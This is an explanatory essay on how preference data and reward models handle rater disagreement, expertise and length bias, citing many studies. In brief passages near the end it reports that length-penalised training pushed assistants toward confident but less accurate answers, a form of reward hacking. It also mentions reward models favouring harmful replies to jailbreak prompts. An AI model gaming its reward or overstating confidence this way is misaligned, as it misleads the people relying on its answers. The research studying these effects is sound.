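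No set of scores could reproduce these labels exactly. Raters favour S over M by odds of 1.5 to 1, and M over L by the same odds, so the Bradley–Terry model requires odds of 2.25 to 1 for S over L, but the real odds are again 1.5 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then finds the closest fit to the pooled choices, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. Here, the closest fit predicts that 57% of raters prefer S to M and 63% prefer S to L.

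Adding another answer can change the winner even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose the raters also see a slightly clumsier version of M, worth 8 to experts and 6 to novices. Everyone prefers M to it, but only the experts prefer S to it. M's Borda count rises to 0.625 and S's only to 0.575, so M now wins. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates especially likely in this kind of data, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. For 20% of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking.

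Raters can also change the winner by misreporting what they like. If the novices all claimed to prefer M to L, M's Borda count would rise to 0.633 and M would beat S. The novices would then get an answer worth 7 to them instead of one worth 0.

Some researchers propose replacing the Borda count with a different voting rule. One alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, trains the assistant to give answers that raters would prefer, on average, to those of any rival assistant. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average value. Here, though, a majority prefers S to each of the other answers, so the method would also choose S and would not help.

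### When the ranking matches the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context acts like random noise, adding to each answer's value an independent amount drawn from the same distribution (which must meet a mild condition). Lapses of attention might fit that description, but expertise does not, because in the example it changes the value of S by 10 points and the value of M by only 2.

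When the condition fails, a better algorithm can't recover the average from the same labels. Suppose novices valued S at 6 instead of 0. They would still prefer L to M and M to S, so every label would stay the same. But the average value of S would rise to 8.4, the highest of the three instead of the lowest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always find the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to raters whose choices are partly random.

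The size of the effect in practice depends on how the raters differ. Shirali and colleagues simulated three equally common types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on their choices. With one anonymous label per comparison, the reward model agreed with the average of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. With labels on which all three types had agreed, it reached 93.9%. This loss of about four points is much milder than the one in the S, M and L example, where I chose the values to make the failure easy to see.

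### What one label per comparison hides

If 60% of labels favour S over L, it could be because raters lean towards S but find the choice difficult, or because 60% of the raters are experts who always choose S and 40% are novices who always choose L. The developer should treat the disagreement as noise in the first case, but in the second the assistant should give experts and novices different answers.

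Collecting labels from several anonymous raters for each comparison shows how often people disagree, but not why. The table gives four invented groups of raters that each produce the same set of labels.

| Raters | Labels favouring S | Two different raters disagree | One rater contradicts their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose S, 40% always choose L | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses S 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
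| 60% are experts who choose S 90% of the time, 40% are novices who choose S 15% of the time | 60% | 48% | 21% |
| 20% always choose S, 80% have no preference and toss a coin | 60% | 48% | 40% |

Only the last column differs, and filling it in requires two labels from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that the gap between the last two columns measures the lasting differences between raters:

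> (disagreement between raters) − (disagreement within a rater) = τ / 2

τ is the variance across raters of each rater's long-run average choice, counting S as +1 and L as −1. It is 0.96 in the first row and 0 in the second. A developer can average the gap over many questions, so each question needs only a few labels.

The fourth group shows that a forced choice also hides raters who don't care. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated labels don't reveal how many such raters there are, but a "no preference" option does. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous forced choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answer or ask for more information. A rule that also used repeated labels and a "no preference" option was reliably correct.

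The proof assumes that raters judge afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would make noise look like a lasting difference between raters. The two labels can instead come from different questions, as long as the data links them to one person. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much raters' preferences vary. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the whole mix of rater types, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

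Linked labels can show a lasting difference between raters, but not that it comes from expertise, since some experts may like long answers. Recording each rater's background directly tests whether expertise explains the difference, and needs only one label per person. If nearly all the pharmacists choose S and nearly all the parents choose L, the split is probably not noise. The record has to cover the question's subject, because a pharmacist may be a novice on pensions.

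Halpern and colleagues note that many training pipelines reduce several labels to a majority vote, which discards the evidence that labellers disagreed. In the example, the reward model would then learn from data in which S always beats L, and the novices' labels would have no effect.

### Scoring an answer with a range

A reward model can be built to flag answers that divide people. In *distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, it gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s:

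> P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Φ converts its input into a probability, much as σ does. Answers that win and lose unpredictably get a large s.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on data from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model did not receive the criterion, so the criterion was hidden context. They measured r², the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves account for. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels, but it fell to 0.53 for one trained on both, which showed that the method could detect the missing context.

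They also used the ranges to make the reward model cautious. They tested this on pairs of answers, one harmful and one safe, to prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

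For the antibiotics question, a cautious score should favour M, which is worth at least 7 to everyone, but the bell-curve version might not. It fits the labels for S, M and L almost perfectly if S has a wide range and the other two have narrow ones, and equally well if L has the wide range instead. In the second case, the cautious score would steer the assistant away from L, the answer novices like best. This ambiguity arises because the formula treats the values of different answers as independent, whereas expertise raises the value of S and lowers that of L. Even when the method identifies a divisive answer, it doesn't show which readers the answer suits.

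### Clues, instructions and larger pools

The prompt sometimes reveals the hidden context. In the original Anthropic data, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to get a harmful reply, and reward models learned to apply the right criterion to each kind of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion to remove this clue. *MiCRo* (2025) uses such clues by combining several Bradley–Terry models, one for each group of raters, with weights that depend on the prompt.

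A reward model could learn to infer readers' expertise from the wording of their questions if the people who wrote the questions also rated the answers. A doctor who types "Pt on amox for CAP" would probably prefer a technical reply, and the model could learn to associate such wording with technical replies. But the wording is evidence about who asked, not who rated. If parents rate the answers to doctors' questions, the model learns which of those answers parents prefer. A plain question such as "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" provides little evidence about either the asker or the rater.

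Developers can also tell raters to judge on someone else's behalf. If the instructions describe an audience of 80% novices and the raters judge correctly for that audience, they will all prefer L, whatever their own tastes. The assistant will then give an answer worth 9.2 on average to that audience, but only 6 to the experts in it. The weakness of this method is that the curse of knowledge can distort the raters' judgement.

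If the instructions to raters name a different audience for each comparison, the reward model needs that audience as an input. Otherwise the audience becomes hidden context, as the helpfulness and harmlessness criteria did. When no audience is named, each rater has to imagine their own.

Adding raters reduces only random error. With 25 labels comparing S and L, chance would give L a majority about 15% of the time. With 1,000 labels that would almost never happen, so the preference for S would be more certain. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues likewise found that the error in estimates based only on choices stopped falling at a fixed level, however much data they added.

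Their remedy is to record how long each rater takes, assuming that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. With some assumptions about how people decide, this recovers the average value even if every rater is anonymous and labels only one pair. They tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later. Those options are quick to read, but the time someone spends on two explanations also depends on how long the explanations are and how well the person knows the vocabulary. Even if the method worked perfectly on the antibiotics answers, it would select M, the best answer for the raters, rather than L, the best for an audience of mostly novices.

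Changing who is in the pool has more effect than enlarging it. If 80% of the raters were novices, as in the audience, L would win 80% of its comparisons and the reward model would rank it first. Experts would still get an answer worth 6 to them instead of 10, because the same ranking is used for everyone. To recruit such a pool, developers would also need to know what their raters and users understand about each subject, which most preference data doesn't record.

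## Who the raters are and where they disagree

Developers collect preference data from crowd workers, paid specialists, visitors to public comparison sites and other language models. They publish little about what any of these raters know. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, but who those workers are is an open question. Anthropic described its 2022 raters in more detail. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote, not for how often they agreed.

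On Chatbot Arena, a public site described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, then picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, which has gathered about 208,000 reactions, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). ChatGPT also sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer (*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In all three cases the rater is also the reader, as in Park and colleagues' study, where students judged answers to their own questions. But the Arena votes don't include the voter's expertise. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed about 136,000 of them from 2025 and could group the voters only by the language of their prompts.

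Academic researchers often leave out the same information. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 43 papers on summarising long texts and found that 16 did not specify what kind of people had judged the summaries. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found details of crowd workers' backgrounds for only eight argument quality datasets. Where researchers described the education of in-house raters, all the raters had been to university.

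It is therefore hard to say how closely raters resemble the people who use assistants. Most of the Copilot users that Palta and colleagues studied seemed to be novices in the subject they were asking about, so raters with a graduate degree in that subject would be a poor match for them. Crowd workers may be closer, but they are adults, so they don't represent users such as a ten-year-old who asks how antibiotics work. Researchers also often require crowd workers to be fluent or native English speakers.

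### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagreed in two datasets, using every rater's label instead of the majority vote. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. Two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowd workers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters came from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowd workers in the United States.

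Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. The table shows the six categories that don't concern refusals to answer.

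| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (how much detail or explanation) | 38% | 44% |
| Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity (expertise the answer assumes) | 10% | 10% |

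In the example for complexity, a user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asked what it meant. One answer presented the thought experiment as Schrödinger's objection to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. The other said it illustrates the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. The raters disagreed even though the prompt contained a clue about the reader, since someone who has only overheard the term probably hasn't heard of the Copenhagen interpretation either.

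If complexity contributes to 10% of the disagreements, it affects about 4% of all MultiPref pairs and 2% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Because the samples are small, the true share of disagreements involving complexity could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large. The categories also overlap, so the percentages in each column, including refusals, add up to about 160%. A rater who finds an answer too long may be objecting to background they already knew, which the researchers might have labelled as verbosity.

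The 10% also doesn't show how often an answer suits one kind of reader and not another. Raters disagree about complexity only if they differ in what they know or in whom they imagine as the reader. If four pharmacists all chose the answer with the transpeptidases, the pair would count as agreed even though a parent would have chosen the other answer. MultiPref is better for finding such differences because it includes both experts and crowd workers and records which group each label came from. Researchers could use it to check whether the two groups preferred different answers on pairs like the one about the cat.

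### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models leave about as large a gap between the scores of two answers when raters disagree about the pair as when they agree, even when training had included every individual label. A model could at least reflect the disagreement by scoring the two answers about equally. The models they trained were based on Llama 3 8B and were tested on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

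The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each model detected contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models, judged by how close their two scores were, got between 0.40 and 0.49. The best models that predicted a range of scores reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is about 0.16 above the best ordinary model trained on the same data but still well short of reliable detection.

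The method that did best on MultiPref adds a term to the bell-curve model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which s is the standard deviation of an answer's value. During training, the difference in value between answers a and b now has this standard deviation:

> √(s(a)² + s(b)² − 2ρ × s(a) × s(b))

A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The new term ρ reflects how similarly raters judge the two answers and rises with the share of raters who called the pair a tie. The method therefore uses ties and strengths of preference, which the earlier version ignored. But ρ can't fall below zero, so it can't represent a case where expertise makes one answer more valuable and the other less.

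The language model that Zhang and colleagues tested as a rater declared a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed (74%) as in those on which they agreed (73%). In a separate test with ambiguous prompts, a model rated answers that covered several meanings 8.5 out of 10 on average, and replies that asked for clarification 6.9. Training on such scores would discourage an assistant from asking what its reader knows.

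### Specialists and lay raters

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had specialists and laypeople judge the same answers. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians chose the better answers to the diet questions, and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers to the mental health questions. Ten lay users for each field did the same, as did GPT-4.

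GPT-4 agreed with the specialists on 64% of diet questions and 60% of mental health questions, but with the lay users on 80% of both. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models mostly on lay preferences. All these percentages are multiples of 4, so they are probably shares of 25 questions in each field, which would make the gap four questions for diet and five for mental health. The figures don't measure how often specialists and lay users agreed with each other. If each group had one overall choice per question, that rate could be anywhere from 44% to 84% for diet.

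The specialists' written reasons are more informative, and show that they caught errors GPT-4 missed, such as a misleading claim about the risk from carbohydrates and an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. The specialists also wanted short, plain answers that clients could follow, whereas GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert psychologist, its agreement with the real psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%. Specialists in other fields might judge differently, because dietitians and psychologists explain things to laypeople for a living and some of the survey questions mentioned clients.

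Newer models agree with specialists more often in some fields. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 agreed with security experts 80% of the time, and over 90% when it had reference documents. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on research reports 68% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, though this comes from only 50 human judgements.

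In an earlier study, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed the reasons raters gave for their choices, using 50 explanations by experts in seven fields and 50 by crowd workers. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and six crowd workers, while crowd workers more often cited conciseness and specific detail. Both groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding factor for each. However, the groups judged different questions, and the crowd workers' explanations were about a third as long, so they had less room to mention any given factor.

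Lay and specialist raters can also agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated models' answers above those written by licensed therapists.

Specialists don't always agree with each other either. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five people with advanced degrees rank long research reports, and pairs of raters agreed on only 55% of comparisons. The raters also scored background separately, which raters have rarely been asked to do. They differed in how much background and other qualities, such as organisation, counted towards their overall rankings. A model's scores matched the raters' rankings 65% of the time when the questions were in or near the raters' field, and 57% of the time when the raters had written the questions about their own research. Hwang and colleagues conclude that model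 judges resemble researchers with general knowledge of a field more than deep experts, but with 60 and 75 comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

Even researchers' labels partly reflect how an answer looks. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. An answer was slightly more likely to win if it cited a wider variety of sources and slightly less likely if it had more citations overall. Hou and colleagues point out that instructions to expert raters often leave the criteria open, and that experts take shortcuts too. The study had no lay raters, so it doesn't show whether expertise affects how people weigh citations.

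### Judging for someone else

When a rater judges an answer meant for someone else, the likely mistake depends on what the rater knows. Experts can spot a missing fact that they expect an answer to contain. One of Xu and colleagues' experts preferred an answer about baldness that gave two causes over one that gave a single theory, and added that both had left out genetics. But experts may overlook a missing step that they fill in without thinking. A pharmacologist, for example, may not notice that "The drug damages the wall, so the cell bursts" leaves out the water pressure. The claim about missing steps is an inference from research on the curse of knowledge, since none of these comparisons counted the steps that experts failed to notice were missing.

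A parent would be more likely to notice the gap, but might also prefer "Antibiotics kill the virus that is making you ill" because it is easy to follow. There is more direct evidence that lay raters miss errors. *LongEval* planted errors in summaries and asked people to detect them. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90%. The freelancers' advantage may have come from careful reading rather than knowledge of the subject. August and colleagues found that newcomers can also feel confident about a simple text that leaves out many of the facts.

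Mixing experts and beginners doesn't make their mistakes cancel out. If three parents and one pharmacist vote on whether a sentence about a virus is correct, the parents can outvote the only person who knows it is wrong. A study could instead ask each group only about what it can judge. For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), people with training in seven fields marked the exact phrases that were wrong or otherwise faulty in answers to 698 questions. Beginners could similarly mark the point where they stopped following.

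Few studies vary the rater's background and the intended reader independently. Szymanski and colleagues varied the raters but kept the intended reader the same. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the questions changed along with the raters' depth of expertise. To separate the two influences, specialists and beginners would both need to judge the same answers twice, once as answers for specialists and once as answers for beginners.

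### How raters read and decide

A rater's label also depends on how much of each answer they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that 300 crowd workers had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Their dataset, PreferRead, records which words each person uncovered and for how long.

Raters comparing two answers skipped more words towards the end of each, especially in the one they rejected. Many had apparently decided before they finished reading. They reread text in 54% of trials, usually the answer they chose, but returned to the prompt in only 26%. Three raters judged each pair, and their agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly and switched between the texts more often.

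These habits could affect how raters judge background detail. Raters may give no credit for a definition at the end of an answer because they never reached it. They may also have forgotten a clue in the prompt, such as "I overheard the term", by the time they choose. Reading through a small moving window is slower than normal reading and may have encouraged skipping. But the answers averaged only about 140 words, and raters may skip even more of the longer answers that current assistants write.

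Some raters may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 and had formed one on the spot in 14. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

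Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. In the same dataset, among 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material, 20% differed by 15 points or more. People were rating chatbot replies, not comparing explanations, and the researchers accept that people's choices are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

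Repeated labels can't reveal every problem of this kind. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. If each applies their own reading consistently, their disagreement will look like a lasting difference in preferences, although clearer instructions might remove it. The comparison between the two antibiotics answers is even less specified, because which one is better depends on the reader the rater has in mind. A pharmacist who imagines a patient on Monday and a colleague on Tuesday could choose a different answer each day and be right both times.

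## Length mistaken for needed detail

Even when every rater has the same reader in mind, a preference label doesn't record why the longer answer won. Take a short explanation, a version with a definition and a version with padding:

An explanation can get longer without giving readers the detail they need. For example, a reader told that "Penicillin damages the bacterial wall, so the cell bursts" may not know why a damaged wall makes the cell burst. Adding "The wall is a tough layer that withstands high water pressure inside the cell" supplies the reason. The answer would be just as long if the added sentence were "This is just one of the many interesting ways in which medicines can work", but the reader still wouldn't know why the cell bursts.

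Both additions are 14 words long. The definition gives a child needed background, while the padding gives no reader any information. A rater who prefers the defined version because a child needs the definition gives the same label as one who prefers it because it looks more thorough. If longer answers usually win, a reward model can fit the labels by scoring length, and it will then reward padding too. *Length bias* is a preference for longer answers that the usefulness of the added text does not explain. A developer who removes the reward for extra words may also remove the reward for the definition.

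### How researchers found the bias

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the apparent benefit of preference training came from longer answers. They trained Llama 7B on three datasets: people's choices between answers to general questions, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences about conversations. On the general questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

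The researchers then compared only answers of similar length from before and after training. Better scores at the same length accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward on general questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from the shift to longer answers.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

> score = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

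On general questions, language models acting as judges preferred answers from the model trained with the length formula over the original model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one percentage point better.

The added words may still have had some value. On general questions, answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers instead picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the average was 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model, made answers more descriptive as well as longer.

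Language models that act as raters have a similar bias. In 2023 Keita Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of comparable quality (cited in Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, 2026). This bias affected AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. They fitted a regression that predicted the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then removed the length term. The corrected win rates agreed better with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, but the correction was incomplete. In a later test, one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers (cited in Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution*,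 2026).

Preference data usually favours longer answers only slightly. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked the longest of five answers for 31% of 5,000 prompts, compared with 20% by chance. But training an assistant magnifies small differences in score, so even a slight preference for length can produce much longer answers.

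### Reward models that penalise length

Developers of newer reward models have curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. The correct solution was either concise, at 171 words on average, or a 477-word rewrite by Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers told to explain more, detail each step and add context. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases.

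To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's activations separately over verbose and concise solutions, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents verbosity. They then removed the component along that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution before and after the correction.

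| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than guessing when the two solutions were of similar length. Its 84% on verbose solutions came from length alone. The other four models chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose, and AllenAI's model gave the higher score to a shorter, wrong solution 44% of the time. The correction narrowed these gaps, although the improvement for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. If Llama introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, part of the original drop may have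 been justified.

A struggling pupil might ask for more explanation, detailed steps and added context. A reward model that lowers the score for these additions steers an assistant away from background the pupil needs. Even a perfectly corrected model would be neutral about the extra text, which suits neither the pupil nor a maths teacher who doesn't need it.

### Filler and completeness

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used five language models as judges and tried to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 *expansion* pairs, a model had lengthened an answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In 25 *truncation* pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer from 485 words to about 182, so the longer version was more complete.

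The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Judges could also declare a tie. A judge that valued only completeness would score zero or below on expansion and choose the full answer in nearly every truncation pair. The middle column gives the results when judges saw each pair in both orders and had to reason step by step and rate criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

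| Judge | Expansion score, plain prompt | Expansion score, with criteria and reasoning | Full answer chosen in truncation pairs, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

The truncation results rule out a blanket preference for short answers, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would also score 100%. The expansion scores are more informative and show that three of the five judges clearly favoured filler under the plain prompt. Asking for criteria and reasoning raised the expansion score for four of the five, even though it brought most judges closer to people's choices on a separate benchmark.

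The test is small, and Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer, so they don't test for padding as intended. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier.

Text that adds no new facts may also help some readers, such as a beginner who needs an everyday comparison to follow a point. The judges were given only the question and the two answers, not the intended reader. Choosing the longer answer might therefore have been good judgement if the reader was a beginner, but bias if the reader was an expert.

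### Long answers to simple requests

Tests of assistants' own answers have the same difficulty. Borisov and colleagues built YapBench from 304 prompts that need only a very short reply: 60 unclear messages such as "42", 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. They wrote the shortest sufficient reply to each and counted how many extra characters each model used. A model's overall score is the average of its three median excesses, one for each type of prompt.

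Among 76 models available by the end of 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest excess, at 23 characters, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, at 1,427. GPT-5.2 had 87, Claude Opus 4.5 had 97 and Gemini 3 Pro had 226. Newer models tended to be wordier, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation. When the researchers asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote several hundred words about Fleming's contaminated dish, the team that turned the mould into a drug, and the Nobel Prize.

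Someone doing a quiz needs only the name, but a pupil writing an essay might want the rest. YapBench sets its baseline for a "typical user" and counts everything beyond it as excess. That includes a note on what a command does, which a beginner might want before running it. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts where detail is useful. Their scores fit the finding by Shaikh and colleagues that assistants often give more than users asked for. But YapBench tests only finished assistants, so the scores don't show that preference training is the cause.

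### Corrections that can remove background

The simplest correction is to subtract λ points from the score for every 100 tokens. Suppose a reward model adds one point for a 40-token definition (an invented figure). The penalty for those tokens is 0.4λ, so the version with the definition scores higher if λ is below 2.5 and lower if λ is above it. Unless the question gives a clue to who is asking, no value of λ provides the definition to novices and spares experts. In terms of the inclusion rule, the penalty is a single c for all readers, including those who need the words.

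When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty, training failed to improve the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with the answers from ordinary training.

A developer can instead estimate how scores vary with length and subtract that relationship, which statisticians call regressing length out:

> corrected score = score − average score of answers of that length

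Subtracting the effect of length from an answer's score assumes that the answer's true value does not depend on its length. If long answers are usually long because they contain definitions that readers need, the method also subtracts the benefit of those definitions. An answer then gets credit only for being better than others of the same length.

Regression can also fail to remove length bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested a 2025 version on five reward models. When they pooled all the questions, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But an assistant's training compares answers to the same question, and among those answers the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. A pooled correlation can arise partly because open questions get longer answers than requests for a date, and perhaps higher scores. Correcting for that doesn't help to choose between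 two answers to one question. The activation-based method of Fein and colleagues reduced the average within questions from 0.10 to 0.04.

Comparing answers of equal length prevents either from winning because it is longer, so an answer with a definition can beat one with padding. But the comparison cannot show whether the definition was worth 14 extra words, which the writer has to decide.

Developers can also balance pairs of unequal length so that the longer answer wins no more often than it loses. This cancels the longer answers' average advantage, including any that was justified. On the general questions in the study by Singhal and colleagues, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Either the model had learned little except length, or length had been a real clue to what raters wanted. Lamparth and colleagues cite more direct evidence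 of harm from a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues. In that study, balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

### Shorter but overconfident

A length penalty can also damage answers in ways unrelated to length. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and this formula:

> modified score = reward model's score − λ × (tokens ÷ 100)

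They did four training runs at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8) and tested the resulting assistants on multiple-choice exam questions and open trivia questions. For the trivia questions, each assistant also stated how likely its answer was to be correct.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
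| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left the multiple-choice results unchanged. But the assistants became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident, neither of which happened when they were trained without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that once the correction removes one unwanted way to get a high score, training pushes the assistant towards another.

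Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, while reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models were on average 23 percentage points less likely to choose a correct answer over an incorrect one when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

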